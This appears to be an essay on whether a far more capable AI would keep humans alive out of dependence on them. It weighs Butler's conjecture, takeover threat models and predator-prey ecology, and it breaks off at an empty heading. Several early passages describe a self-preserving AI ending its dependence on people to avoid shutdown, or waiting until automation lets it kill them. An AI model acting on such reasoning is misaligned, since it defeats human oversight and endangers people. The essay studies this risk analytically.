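# Whether a far more capable agent has lasting reasons to keep a weaker one alive

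## The argument that the strong need the weak

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Researchers worry that one could be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Some writers think people would survive even a misaligned superintelligence because it would need them. They often borrow from ecology and argue that the strong have a self-interested reason to keep the weak alive, since a predator that eats its last prey goes hungry.

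The argument is attractive because it assumes little. If self-interest alone would lead an AI to keep people alive, nobody has to work out how to give it good goals. People can also partly check the argument against biology and economic history, which contain many cases of a strong party living beside a weak one, with varying outcomes for the weak.

### Butler's conjecture

The idea is older than the electronic computer. On 13 June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in the province who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*. Butler had read Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* and treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants or animals had. He expected machines to become supreme and humans to be to them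 what horses and dogs are to humans.

Butler suggested, in the text preserved in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), that "the machines will treat us kindly" because they depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. Machines need people to feed them, mend them, help them reproduce and turn dead ones into new machines. He wrote that if every animal in Great Britain except man died and all foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible, and that machines without people would be as badly off or worse.

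By "kindly", though, Butler meant the way people treat livestock. He thought that people treated sheep and cattle with great kindness on the whole, and that eating meat had added to the animals' happiness. He also thought machines would depend entirely on people to reproduce only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", and he expected people to help develop them because it was in their interest. The letter ends with a call for war to the death against every machine, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that machines would treat people well. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of it. Two years later, he argued in the same newspaper that machines were extra limbs of the human body rather than a rival race.

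Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, call the idea Butler's conjecture, and it still has supporters. Four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, give a clear version in their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They point out that AI systems could not maintain themselves without the energy, raw materials, chips and networks that people supply. They argue that AI therefore depends on humans as humans depend on oxygen-producing plants, and that a superintelligence would presumably see this and try to preserve humanity. The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) gives a more cheerful version in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* He observes that people already spend their working lives building server farms, adding chip factories and mining rare earths, and asks why any superintelligence would want to be rid of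 such help.

Both modern versions of the argument have the same time limit as Butler's. Richards and colleagues allow that if mining, shipping, power plants, chip-making and the rest of the supply chain were all fully automatic, a superintelligence might decide that humans were superfluous and kill them. They thought such automation unlikely for the foreseeable future, mainly because robotics was progressing much more slowly than software. Stock does not believe in the doomsday scenarios, but he describes how an AI could carry one out by waiting a hundred years, while people built robots able to do everything that people do, and then acting. Supporters and critics of the argument therefore agree that the need for humans could end, but disagree about how soon, and about whether anything else would protect people afterwards.

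Critics add that being useful is not enough. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans are useful for many things but the best solution to hardly any of them. Its example is chess, where a human and an AI together beat a human alone but lose to an AI alone. Some people reply that a superintelligence would value human input for its variety. According to the site, a superintelligence could design many different AI minds that would be more varied than people and cheaper to run.

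The argument rests on dependence, meaning how much the stronger party would lose if the weaker one disappeared. That loss can be much smaller than the value of the weaker party's work, because the stronger party can turn to its next-best option. Suppose human technicians keep an AI's data centres running, and their work is worth 100 a year to the AI after subtracting their upkeep. Robots could do the same work at a net value of 95, so the AI would lose only 5 a year if the technicians vanished. If better robots raised the 95 to 101, the AI would gain by replacing the technicians, even though they had become no worse at their jobs.

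### The predator and the invasive species

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) briefly consider the ecological form of the argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they ask whether humans and AIs could strike a mutually beneficial deal. They call this a hopeful possibility and note that groups of humans, and even different species, manage to cooperate. They also accept that a predator "cannot hunt its prey to extinction", since it needs the prey to survive.

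They reply that nature does not always supply such protection, since many species have gone extinct. They also suggest that an invasive species, which arrives from elsewhere and outcompetes a native one, may be a closer comparison than a predator and its prey. Predator and prey occupy different ecological niches (roughly, ways of making a living), whereas AI developers explicitly design their systems to do what humans have traditionally done, which puts the systems in the human niche. A native species that is outcompeted tends to end up in a diminished role, if it survives at all. They add that human activity is now causing a mass extinction that nobody intends.

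It matters whether the stronger agent is compared to a predator or to a competitor. A predator wants the prey itself, but a competitor wants the resources the weaker party is using, so it has no reason to regret that party's disappearance.

Bengio and colleagues also describe deterrence, which can protect a weaker side even if the stronger side does not need it. Two countries with nuclear weapons may keep the peace because each knows that an attack could end in its own destruction. That peace is stable only while neither side can be sure of winning. Bengio and colleagues argue that a deal between humans and a self-preserving AI would likely hold until the AI became capable of a takeover.

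They also make a point that counts directly against Butler's argument. An AI that wants to preserve itself has to worry about people switching it off, so it may be rational for it to end its dependence on humans. If that is right, dependence gives the stronger party a reason to keep the weaker party alive for now, but also a reason to look for a way of doing without it. Richards and colleagues stress the first reason, and trust that each step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene.

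### Four relationships between species

Ecologists sort relationships between species by who gains and who loses. The examples below follow the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Introduction to Species Interactions*, and the last column adds what the coexistence argument depends on.

| Relationship | Example | Who gains and who loses | What the stronger party loses if the weaker disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
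| Predation: one party kills and eats the other | A lion eats an antelope | The lion gains, the antelope loses | A source of food |
| Competition: both use the same limited resources | Blue mussels and barnacles share a strip of shore | Each does worse because of the other | Nothing, and it gains room |
| Mutualism: each does better than it would without the other | Algae feed a coral and take nutrients from it | Both gain | The benefit that its partner supplied |
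| Indifference: one party takes no account of the other | A walking elephant crushes insects | The insects lose, the elephant is unaffected | Nothing |

Ecologists call what the elephant does amensalism, meaning harm to one party with no effect on the other. Indifference can also be harmless, when two species have so little in common that neither affects the other. In the AI debate, a well-known example of the harmful kind is Yudkowsky's remark, which Newport quotes in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, that people who build a skyscraper where an ant heap stood are not trying to kill the ants.

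Much of the disagreement over coexistence is about which kind of ecological relationship humans and AI have. Richards and colleagues call it mutualism and deny that there is any competition, because people give AI systems their resources. Bengio and colleagues expect competition. Both could be right at different times. Macmillan's *Species Interactions Vary in Direction and Strength across a Continuum* states that the effects of one species on another vary in direction as well as strength, and that the categories are not always clear-cut. Butler's own model of a farmer and his sheep combines two kinds of relationship, since the farmer feeds and protects the sheep but also eats them.

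### Dynamics, evolution and decision

Even when the stronger party depends on the weaker, that dependence does not by itself keep the weaker party alive. It can lead to survival in three quite different ways, and people who say that a predator "cannot" exterminate its prey rarely specify which they mean.

Population dynamics can keep predators from wiping out their prey. When prey become rare, predators starve, and with fewer predators the prey can recover. No animal has to plan this or hold back. The Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard mathematical description of predator and prey numbers, include this feedback. Butler described it too, in a dialogue on Darwin that the Press published in December 1862. Settlers had brought cats to New Zealand, and the cats had multiplied on a diet of quail. Once the cats had thinned out the larks too, and had only the occasional dead lamb to eat, famine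 would kill them in large numbers. But in Butler's account, the quail were already much reduced while the cats were still thriving, because the cats could eat larks. Predators starve when they run short of food in general, which may be too late for any one kind of prey. This feedback would protect humans only if a shortage of humans shrank the AI population before the last humans were gone.

Restraint might instead evolve if predators that take less than they could leave more descendants in the long run, perhaps because their prey lasts. Restraint would then spread by inheritance, again without foresight. Butler's dialogue shows why this can't be assumed. He wrote that famine kills the weaker and less cunning cats while the strongest and smartest survive, so selection produces better hunters. Lo and Zhao raise a similar difficulty for AI. They treat families of AI systems as lineages that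 copy themselves, vary and compete for computing resources, and they ask when behaviour that benefits humans would spread among them. Mutual benefit alone is not enough. If one lineage spends resources on helping people, and healthier, more numerous people are good for every lineage, its rivals benefit without spending anything. Helping can spread only if people direct their support to the lineages that help. Lo and Zhao therefore give Butler's conjecture a conditional answer, and they warn that the conditions may fail as AI becomes more autonomous.

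The remaining possibility is that an agent foresees what it would lose and chooses to hold back, as a farmer does who keeps breeding stock through a hungry winter. Richards and colleagues have this in mind when they say that a superintelligence would recognise its dependence. The hopeful case looks strongest here, since a superintelligence would presumably foresee consequences better than any lion. But the agent also has to care enough about the future to give up something now, and be able to stop others from taking what it leaves. An agent that saw it depended on humans could also look for a substitute.

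Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the others. Lynxes decline when hares are scarce, but that is not evidence about whether a planner would spare humans. A predator that wiped out its prey also does not show that an agent with foresight would have done the same.

### What makes an incentive stable

A stable incentive is a reason to keep the weaker party alive that persists as the stronger party's power and options grow. Fear of retaliation fades as the stronger party becomes more powerful, regardless of its other options. The stronger party also needs the weaker one less once it finds a substitute, even if the balance of power hasn't changed.

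*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes two ways humans could last alongside a superintelligence: they stay useful to it, or it cares about them in particular. Usefulness gives lasting protection only if no substitute ever becomes more efficient, counting the land and energy that people use. Care doesn't depend on the lack of a better substitute, and humans protect gorillas without needing them. But the argument from need is meant to hold even if a superintelligence has none of the goals its developers hoped for, and caring about people is one of those goals.

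The incentive also protects only what the agent needs. A superintelligence that needed ten thousand technicians would have a reason to keep that many, in whatever condition the work required, but not a reason to keep eight billion people free and comfortable. Butler at least acknowledged such terms when he compared the humans that machines would keep to contented sheep.

### What an analogy can establish

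An ecological case can show that a mechanism works under stated conditions. For example, if a predator lives on one kind of prey, the predator's starvation may protect that prey, provided that predator numbers fall quickly enough when prey is scarce and the prey can recover. Showing that AI meets those conditions requires separate evidence about what it runs on, who supplies it, and how easily it could replace its suppliers.

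*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), a mathematical model of mutualism between people and AI, rightly treats ecological mutualism as only "a useful analytical analogy" and says the relationship depends on incentives, feedback and the surrounding environment. The pessimists' comparison of AI to an invasive species calls for the same caution, and Bengio and colleagues fairly say only that it "may be" more apt. An invasive plant harms its neighbours by taking their light and water, but an AI that takes over a person's job has not yet taken that person's food. For the comparison to hold, one would have to show that AI and humans will compete for something people need to live, such as land or energy.

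Counting cases doesn't help much either, because the result depends almost entirely on which cases are counted. Most pairs of species coexist, which might suggest that humans and AI probably would too, but most pairs of species hardly meet. The figure would be very different if one counted only pairs in which the stronger species had recently arrived, or only those in which it wanted the same land as the weaker one.

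Single cases are better at testing claims that allow no exceptions. For example, one predator that ate its only prey down to the last animal would refute the claim that a predator cannot hunt its prey to extinction.

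## Predators and prey in equations and in the laboratory

Biologists have put predators in a dish with a single kind of prey to see whether the predators would eat them all. They had some reason to expect that some prey would survive. In the 1920s the American Alfred Lotka and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra independently published the same pair of equations for predators and prey, in which neither species can wipe out the other.

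### The Lotka-Volterra equations

Volterra became interested in predators and prey through a study of fish catches. Hosni and Vulpiani (2018), in *Data Science and the Art of Modelling*, describe how Umberto D'Ancona, Volterra's future son-in-law, studied the catch at three Adriatic ports from 1903 to 1923. Cartilaginous fish, the group that includes sharks and rays, eat smaller fish, and their share of the catch rose during the First World War, when there was very little fishing. To explain this, Volterra borrowed from the physics of gases and treated the fish like colliding molecules. He assumed that big fish eat small ones in a fixed share of their encounters.

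The equations are:

Prey: dN/dt = rN − aNP

Predators: dP/dt = eaNP − mP

N is the number of prey, P is the number of predators, and dN/dt and dP/dt are the rates at which those numbers change. Without predators, each prey animal adds r new ones a month and food never runs short, which gives the term rN. The attack rate, a, is the fraction of the prey that one predator kills a month, so one predator kills aN prey and P predators kill aNP. Each kill yields e new predators, which gives the term eaNP. Predators die at the rate m, so without prey their number falls toward zero.

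Take r = 0.5, a = 0.01, e = 0.1 and m = 0.2. Prey numbers hold steady when births equal kills, at P = r/a = 50. Predator numbers hold steady at N = m/(ea) = 200. Each month, the 200 prey produce 100 young and the 50 predators eat two prey each. Those 100 meals produce ten young predators, replacing the ten that die. The formulas also account for D'Ancona's sharks. Fishing lowers r and raises m, which means fewer predators and more prey, and a pause in fishing does the opposite.

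Doubling the attack rate to 0.02 lowers the balance to 100 prey and 25 predators. Better hunters leave fewer prey, and the smaller stock of prey feeds fewer predators. The predators as a whole do worse when each of them hunts better, and nothing in the equations makes them hold back.

In the equations, predator and prey populations that start away from equilibrium cycle around it forever, as the predators starve and the prey recover in turn. Canuto and Mazza (2019), in *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation*, fit the equations to the lynx and hare records from northern Canada, but add that recent data suggest the model is too simple.

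The higher the prey's peak, the lower their numbers fall afterward. Let x be the number of prey divided by its balance value. Then x − ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm, is the same when prey numbers are highest and when they are lowest. In the first example, prey that peak at 400 fall to about 81, and prey that peak at 1,000 fall to about 7. If the attack rate doubles and the prey still peak at 1,000, they fall to less than a twentieth of one animal.

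### A twentieth of an animal

In the equations, prey recover from that easily. The prey equation can also be written as dN/dt = N(r − aP), where births and kills are both proportional to the number of prey left. Predators therefore keep taking a fraction of the remaining prey, which never reduces the number to zero. Meanwhile the predators starve, and once fewer than r/a of them are left, the prey start to increase again. The equations allow fractions of an animal, so the prey recover from a twentieth of an animal as surely as from fifty animals.

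Ecologists know this as the atto-fox problem. *Effect of population size in a Prey-Predator model* (2011) quotes the source of the name, D. Mollison's critique of a model of an epidemic among foxes. In the model, the density of infected foxes fell to about one atto-fox (10⁻¹⁸ of a fox) per square kilometre behind the first wave, and the second wave started from that remnant.

Real animals come in whole numbers, so a realistic model needs a floor, a density below which a population counts as zero. *Statistics of extinction and survival in Lotka-Volterra systems* compares the same simulated community with and without one. Without a floor, population densities sometimes fell to around 10⁻¹⁶ and then climbed back to roughly where they had started. With a floor of one millionth, the community always got stuck in a state with at least one population missing.

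Chance makes extinction more likely, because a run of bad luck in births and deaths can finish off a small population that would have recovered on average. Parker and Kamenev (2009), in *Extinction in Lotka-Volterra model*, added this effect, called demographic stochasticity, to the equations. They found that when whole animals mix freely in one place, one species or the other always goes extinct. Sometimes the predators go first, which saves the prey. According to a 2017 review, *Stochastic population dynamics in spatially extended predator-prey systems*, they estimated that the average number of cycles before extinction is proportional to S^1.5/L^0.5, where S is the size of the smaller population and L the size of the larger. Doubling the attack rate halves both populations, which halves the average number of cycles before extinction.

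Starvation feedback can still protect the prey very well if it starts early enough. *The role of mathematical modelling in understanding prokaryotic predation* describes an early study of bacteria that prey on other bacteria, in which the researcher fitted the Lotka-Volterra model to measured kill rates. The fit implied that the predators needed about 700,000 prey cells per millilitre to sustain themselves. At that density a teaspoon of water still holds over three million prey, so hunger would reduce the number of predators long before they came close to eating the last one.

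### Predators that get full

In the Lotka-Volterra model, doubling the number of prey always doubles the number each predator kills. Ecologists call the relation between prey density and each predator's kill rate the functional response, and this linear version is Type I. Real predators need time to subdue, eat and digest what they catch. If each kill takes a handling time h, a predator kills aN/(1 + ahN) prey a month. This rate is close to aN when prey are scarce but levels off at 1/h when they are abundant, which is called a Type II response. In a Type III response, predators also kill disproportionately few of a prey species while it is rare, for instance because they are busy hunting a more common one.

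Michael Rosenzweig and Robert MacArthur built the Type II response into a model in 1963, and they gave the prey a carrying capacity K, the population that the environment can support:

Prey: dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP/(1 + ahN)

Predators: dP/dt = eaNP/(1 + ahN) − mP

If the attack rate is too low, the predators die out and the prey settle at their carrying capacity, K. If it is somewhat higher, both species settle at steady numbers. At still higher rates their numbers cycle, and *Global analysis of a predator-prey model with variable predator search rate* (2019) notes that they end up on the same cycle whatever the starting numbers.

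Predator and prey coexist steadily only within a narrow range of attack rates. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022) gives the upper limit as 1 + 1/τ times the lowest attack rate on which the predator can survive, where τ is the share of its time that a predator spends handling prey when the two species are in balance. With the earlier values of r, e and m, a K of 1,000, and a handling time of a twentieth of a month (a day and a half) per kill, a predator must eat two prey a month to replace itself. It therefore spends a tenth of its time handling prey, and the factor is 11. Steady coexistence then requires an attack rate between about 0.0022 and 0.024. The predator can double its attack rate from 0.01 to 0.02 and both populations stay steady, but at 0.03 they begin to cycle.

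Beyond the limit, the prey's low point falls exponentially as the attack rate rises. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg write that this soon drives any finite prey population extinct, and the predators after it. They also think it implausible that wild species stay inside the range by luck, because animals hunt and hide in so many ways that the relevant quantity should vary by much more than a factor of a hundred. Their explanation is that predators have evolved restraint.

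Stability depends partly on the attack rate multiplied by the carrying capacity, K, so giving the prey more food has the same effect on stability as making the predator a better hunter. In the example with an attack rate of 0.01, raising K from 1,000 to 2,500 is enough to start the cycles. Rosenzweig called this the paradox of enrichment in 1971. The number of prey at which the two populations balance does not depend on K, so the extra food supports more predators instead, and their numbers then overshoot. *Estimates of size of cycle in a predator-prey system II* (2023) proves that both species can be very scarce for a long part of each cycle, and that a large carrying capacity makes them more vulnerable.

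Random births and deaths lead to extinction here, as they do in the simpler model. When *Extinction of oscillating populations* (2015) replaces the smooth cycle with whole foxes and rabbits, at least one of the two species eventually dies out. In *Predation effects on mean time to extinction under demographic stochasticity* (2012), which models small prey populations, the expected time to extinction depends exponentially on handling time, the time a predator takes to deal with each catch. A slightly quicker predator can therefore make the prey's expected survival much shorter. *Stochastic persistence and extinction for degenerate stochastic Rosenzweig-MacArthur model* (2025) proves that large enough random swings in the prey's growth rate destroy both species, but predation isn't really the cause, because swings of that size would kill off the prey even without predators.

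### Refuges and other food

A refuge is a place or condition in which predators cannot reach prey. Suppose that 100 prey can always hide. The kill term in the Lotka-Volterra equations becomes a(N − 100)P, and the balance moves from 200 prey to 300, made up of the 100 in hiding and the 200 that the predators need in the open to maintain their numbers. Doubling the attack rate lowers the total to 200. Raising it further brings the total closer to 100 but never below, so the refuge protects the prey from any improvement in hunting unless the predators learn to get into it.

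Other prey can give a species a chance to recover if predators switch to more common prey whenever it becomes rare. But other prey can also keep the predators thriving while the species dwindles, as larks did for Butler's cats. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg examined the experiments in a review of the paradox of enrichment. Extra food had made the cycles more violent only where there was one prey species. Where there were several, extra food generally did not bring on cycles, but the prey that suited the predators best declined. Less suitable prey presumably replaced it in their diet, which is good for the predators and for stability.

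### Gause's test tubes

The Russian biologist Georgii Gause wanted to see Volterra's cycles in living animals, but he got a different result, which he describes in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He used two single-celled species, the predator *Didinium nasutum* and its prey *Paramecium caudatum*, which lives on bacteria. *Didinium* needs a fresh *Paramecium* about every three hours and seizes whatever it happens to bump into, so predator and prey meet much like the colliding molecules in Volterra's analogy.

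Gause put five *Paramecium* in a small tube with half a cubic centimetre of oat broth, and two days later he added three *Didinium*. The predators multiplied, ate every *Paramecium* and then died. Gause repeated the experiment many times, adding the predators earlier or later and sometimes using a large vessel with hundreds of thousands of animals, and he always got the same result.

Gause traced it to something the equations leave out. A hungry *Didinium* keeps dividing into smaller and smaller animals, which can still attack. When Gause moved three normal *Didinium* to a medium with no prey, he had an average of 7.1 small ones a day later. In the Lotka-Volterra model the predators should have been dying off by then, but they had more than doubled. Gause and a colleague, Witt, worked out a more realistic equation. It had a balance point that the two species could circle, but at such low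 numbers that chance would destroy any cycle.

Next Gause gave the prey a refuge, a layer of sediment that *Paramecium* could enter but *Didinium* could not. He put five prey and three predators in each of 30 tubes and counted the survivors after two days. In four tubes the predators had eaten all the prey. The other 26 still held both species, with 2 to 38 prey each. He examined another 25 tubes after six days, and in eight of them the predators had died out and only prey remained. The refuge had saved the prey in those eight tubes, but the predators had starved because they could not reach them.

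Gause did get repeated cycles by adding animals from outside. Every third day he put one *Paramecium* and one *Didinium* into a dish with no refuge. The predators still ate all the prey each time, but the next *Paramecium* he added started a new population. He also saw cycles much like Volterra's when he used a predator that attacks far less intensively, a *Paramecium* feeding on yeast. In that experiment he removed some of the predators himself and kept the liquid slowly stirred. He concluded that such cycles need very special conditions and that most real predators attack too intensively to produce them.

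Later work with the same predator supports the same conclusion. Luckinbill (1973), in *Coexistence in laboratory populations of Paramecium aurelia and its predator Didinium nasutum*, added methyl cellulose, a thickener, to the water so that the animals met less often. Predator and prey lasted longer together, though their numbers swung more and more widely. Luckinbill (1974), in *The effects of space and enrichment on a predator-prey system*, compared containers of different sizes. *Didinium* caught every *Paramecium* in small containers, but in large ones it made them scarce without catching them all. When he added plenty of bacteria for the prey to eat, *Didinium* caught every *Paramecium* in the large containers too, an example of the paradox of enrichment.

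### Mites on oranges

Gause's refuge was a fixed place. In *Experimental studies on predation*, the entomologist Carl Huffaker (1958) tested whether prey could survive by moving about. He used the six-spotted mite, which feeds on oranges, as prey and another mite, *Typhlodromus occidentalis*, as the predator. He laid oranges out on trays, sometimes scattered among rubber balls of the same size, and covered part of each orange with paper and wax to control how much food it offered. In the simpler layouts, the prey multiplied once, then the predators ate most or all of them and starved. Spacing the oranges out among the balls did not prevent this.

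Huffaker succeeded with a tray of 120 oranges, each with a twentieth of its surface exposed and one prey mite on it at the start. He put barriers of petroleum jelly between groups of oranges to slow down walking mites. He also added small wooden posts and an electric fan, because the prey can drop on silk threads and drift on the air, and the predators can't. Macmillan's *Populations of consumers and consumed populations fluctuate in regular cycles* reports three full cycles in eight months, with the prey dying out on one orange while colonising another ahead of the predators. The predators eventually overexploited the prey even here, but Huffaker had shown that the prey did not need a permanent hiding place, so long as they could reach new oranges before the predators did.

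In 1963 Huffaker and colleagues kept predatory and prey mites alive together for 490 days, on three wire shelves with the prey's food widely spread, until a disease ended the experiment. When they tripled the food and changed nothing else, the predators overexploited the prey at the end of the first crash every time.

In an earlier paper also titled *Experimental studies on predation*, Huffaker and Kennett (1956) described a more durable arrangement on strawberry plants, between the cyclamen mite and a predatory mite that needs it to breed. When cyclamen mites become very rare, the plant shelters the survivors well, and the predators live on honeydew, a sugary liquid, until the prey recover. The numbers of both species rose and fell fairly regularly. Here the honeydew did little harm to the prey, because it kept the predators alive without letting them multiply.

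### A year of algae and rotifers

For decades, predator–prey cycles in the laboratory either faded or ended in extinction. The best evidence that they can last comes from *Long-term cyclic persistence in an experimental predator–prey system* (Blasius, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020). The researchers grew rotifers, tiny freshwater animals, with single-celled green algae as prey. They used a 0.8-litre chemostat, a vessel into which fresh medium constantly flows while the same amount of liquid flows out, carrying organisms with it. They kept temperature and light constant and counted both species every day.

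One culture ran for more than a year and went through over 50 cycles, or about 300 generations of rotifers. Four more runs with the same species and two with a different alga also kept cycling. In the five runs with the same alga, a cycle took 6.7 days on average. For about two thirds of the time, the rotifers peaked roughly a quarter of a cycle after the algae, as theory predicts. The rest of the time this regular lag disappeared, but it always returned.

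This is a success for the old theory, and it counts against any claim that an unprotected prey species is doomed. The vessel had no refuge, patches or immigration, but it held a great many algae. A density of a million per millilitre, which is within the measured range, comes to 800 million in the vessel, so 80,000 would be left even if all but one in ten thousand disappeared. The outflow also held the predators back, removing rotifers at a rate of 0.55 a day whether or not they were well fed. In the model that Blasius and colleagues fitted to their data, the natural death rate was only 0.15, so the outflow accounted for nearly four fifths of the predators' losses. When the team increased the flow in a further experiment, the cycles died away, as their model predicted.

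The result was also hard to get. Blasius recalls in the University of Oldenburg's *New Publication in Nature* that the first cultures fluctuated irregularly and that the team tried different algae and conditions. They had to abandon many runs because of contamination or equipment failures.

### Can a predator hunt its prey to extinction?

A predator's dependence on its prey does not by itself keep the prey alive. *Didinium* had nothing else to eat in Gause's tubes, yet it repeatedly ate all the prey and then starved.

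A species can survive even if predators wipe it out in one place, as they do in a test tube. Gause described scale insects in New Mexico whose enemies wipe them out on one patch of shrubs after another. The species survives because the wind and the feet of birds carry its young to shrubs that the enemies haven't found yet. But Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg point out that in models with many patches, the predators still die out if their attack rate is too high for the speed at which they spread. They add that ecologists rarely see the local booms and crashes that these models predict, so patchiness probably isn't what keeps most predators and prey together.

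The prey lasted where thick liquid, petroleum jelly, sediment or a pump that removed predators protected them, or where the predator was bad at finding scarce food. All of these are limits on the predator. This matters for the argument that a superintelligence would keep people alive because it needed them, since a growing gap in capability tends to remove limits of that kind. In the worked examples using the Lotka-Volterra model, doubling the attack rate reduced the low point from seven animals to a small fraction of one. A superintelligence might still hold back out of foresight, but that protection would be separate from the ecological feedback.

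That feedback also has to be fast. *Didinium* delayed its effects for a day or so by dividing into smaller animals, long enough to finish the prey. An AI with working data centres and a warehouse of spare parts could delay them for much longer. If the people who made its chips disappeared, it might not lose any computing power until the spares ran out, and by then there could be nobody left to make more.

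## Whether evolution makes predators spare their prey

Most wild predators live alongside their prey, although steady coexistence in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model requires an attack rate within a narrow range. Gause's predators had a few days to eat their prey or starve, but wild predators have had millions of years to evolve, and perhaps they have evolved to hunt less than they could. If so, a strong species can come to spare a weak one without anyone forcing it to, and people who compare a superintelligence to a predator have a better argument than Gause's experiments gave them. Biologists have disagreed since 1960 about whether predators evolve this restraint.

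### Slobodkin and Wynne-Edwards

Biologists use the term prudent predation for taking less prey than one could, so that the prey population lasts. The American ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin proposed that wild predators had evolved to do this. According to Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, he started from measurements of how much energy passes from one level of a food chain to the next. The field figures were close to the most that an experimenter could harvest from grazing animals in the laboratory, so wild predators seemed to take about as much as a good manager would.

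In 1962 the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued, much more broadly, that the main function of animal territories, breeding hierarchies and display grounds is to keep numbers down. Many birds defend territories, and a bird without one usually does not breed. In other species only high-ranking animals breed, or males gather at display grounds where a few of them get most of the matings. In *Population Control in Animals*, Wynne-Edwards (1964) told general readers that most animals keep fairly constant numbers because their social behaviour limits breeding before they overexploit their food.

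He still had to explain how such habits evolved, since an animal that breeds less leaves fewer young to inherit the habit. He proposed group selection, in which a trait evolves because groups that have it outlast or outgrow groups that lack it. Populations that held back would outlast those that bred without limit, which would eat up their food and die out.

### Why the greedy take over

When a greedy predator turns up in a restrained group, its descendants can displace the restrained predators if greedy animals leave more offspring. Suppose half the predators in an area are restrained and half are greedy, and a restrained predator leaves 0.8 times as many offspring as a greedy one. After one generation, the restrained share falls to 0.8/1.8, or 44%. After ten generations, the ratio of restrained to greedy predators is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so the restrained share is just under 10%. After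 twenty, it is about 1%.

This happens even if all the predators would gain from restraint. Suppose predators in an all-greedy population leave one offspring each, while those in an all-restrained population leave 1.5 because their prey stays plentiful. A single greedy newcomer among the restrained predators hunts the same plentiful prey and leaves 1.5/0.8, or nearly 1.9. Its descendants spread, prey becomes scarcer for everyone, and the average falls from 1.5 towards 1. Throughout this decline, a greedy predator still leaves more offspring than a restrained one. Economists and biologists call this a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gets the whole benefit of taking more but shares the harm with all the other users.

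The British biologist John Maynard Smith made this objection in 1964. In an interview with Web of Stories, he recalled a talk in Oxford with three other biologists, David Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain. They agreed that Wynne-Edwards's ideas were interesting but false, and that a little-known researcher, W. D. Hamilton, had a different idea that was right. Hamilton had worked out when genes can spread by leading an animal to help its relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. In *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, Maynard Smith (1964) named Hamilton's idea kin selection and distinguished it from group selection.

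Maynard Smith thought group selection needed three conditions. Groups must stay apart for a while, or greedy animals will get into all of them. One or a few founders must start each group, or no group would consist only of restrained animals. A greedy group that runs out of food must not be able to move straight onto its neighbours' food.

He then imagined mice that live in haystacks. One fertilised female founds each colony, her descendants breed there for several generations, and then all the mice leave, mate at random and start again. He assumed that the aggressive version of a gene replaces the docile version in any haystack that has both. The founding female and her mate carry four copies of the gene between them, so if half the copies in the population are docile, only one haystack in 16 starts with no aggressive copies. That haystack would have to send out 15 times as many mice as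 each of the others to keep the docile version at 50%.

People still disagree about whether this was a fair test. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9 Anatomy of a Model Continued*, objects that Maynard Smith gave the docile gene the greatest possible disadvantage within a haystack. The blog post *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012) points out that the rest of the model favored group selection, because it included the isolation and single founding females that group selection needs. Both points seem right. A milder assumption about takeover makes restraint easier to maintain, but Wynne-Edwards described nothing that would stop greedy animals from spreading inside his groups.

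The American biologist George Williams went further in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He said he would spend four chapters defending the thesis that "group-related adaptations do not, in fact, exist" (quoted in Wilson, 2017, *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*). Much of what looks like restraint has a selfish explanation. A bird that lays four large eggs instead of eight small ones may raise more chicks that way. If so, it is already breeding as fast as it can, and its smaller clutch does not spare its prey.

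### Slobodkin's selfish route to prudence

Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin raised the same objection against Slobodkin in 1973. They argued that prudent predators could evolve only by group selection, which was unlikely to happen.

Slobodkin replied in 1974 that prudence didn't need group selection. He based his argument on reproductive value, roughly the number of offspring an animal can still expect to have. A herd loses four future fawns when a wolf kills a healthy young female that would have had four more, but none when it kills an old deer that will never breed again. Old and sick deer are also the easiest to catch, so a wolf that only wants an easy meal will take mostly the animals the herd can best spare, and will look prudent without giving anything up.

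Virginia Maiorana replied to Slobodkin in 1976, as did David Mertz and Michael Wade. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg cite both replies for the view that differences among prey of different ages can reduce overexploitation but do not seem to solve the problem. Slobodkin's argument is about which prey a predator takes, and a predator can still take too many. Once the old deer are gone, a hungry wolf has reason to hunt the young ones. The protection also depends on healthy deer being hard to catch, so a better hunter would weaken it.

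Others hoped that the prey would evolve fast enough to protect themselves. In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that they should, because prey that lose a chase die, while the predator only misses a meal. William Schaffer and Rosenzweig had already shown that predator and prey can evolve towards steady coexistence if the prey evolves faster. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of predator—prey systems*, the limb bones of animals from open country suggest that prey evolved faster than their predators. But Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg cite several studies of food webs in which the traits that decide who can eat whom changed much more slowly in the prey. A predator that evolves faster than its prey could become so much better at catching it that the prey dies out, and then the predator does too. Humans could hardly adapt faster than AI, since a human generation takes decades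 and developers release new models every few months.

### When restraint can spread

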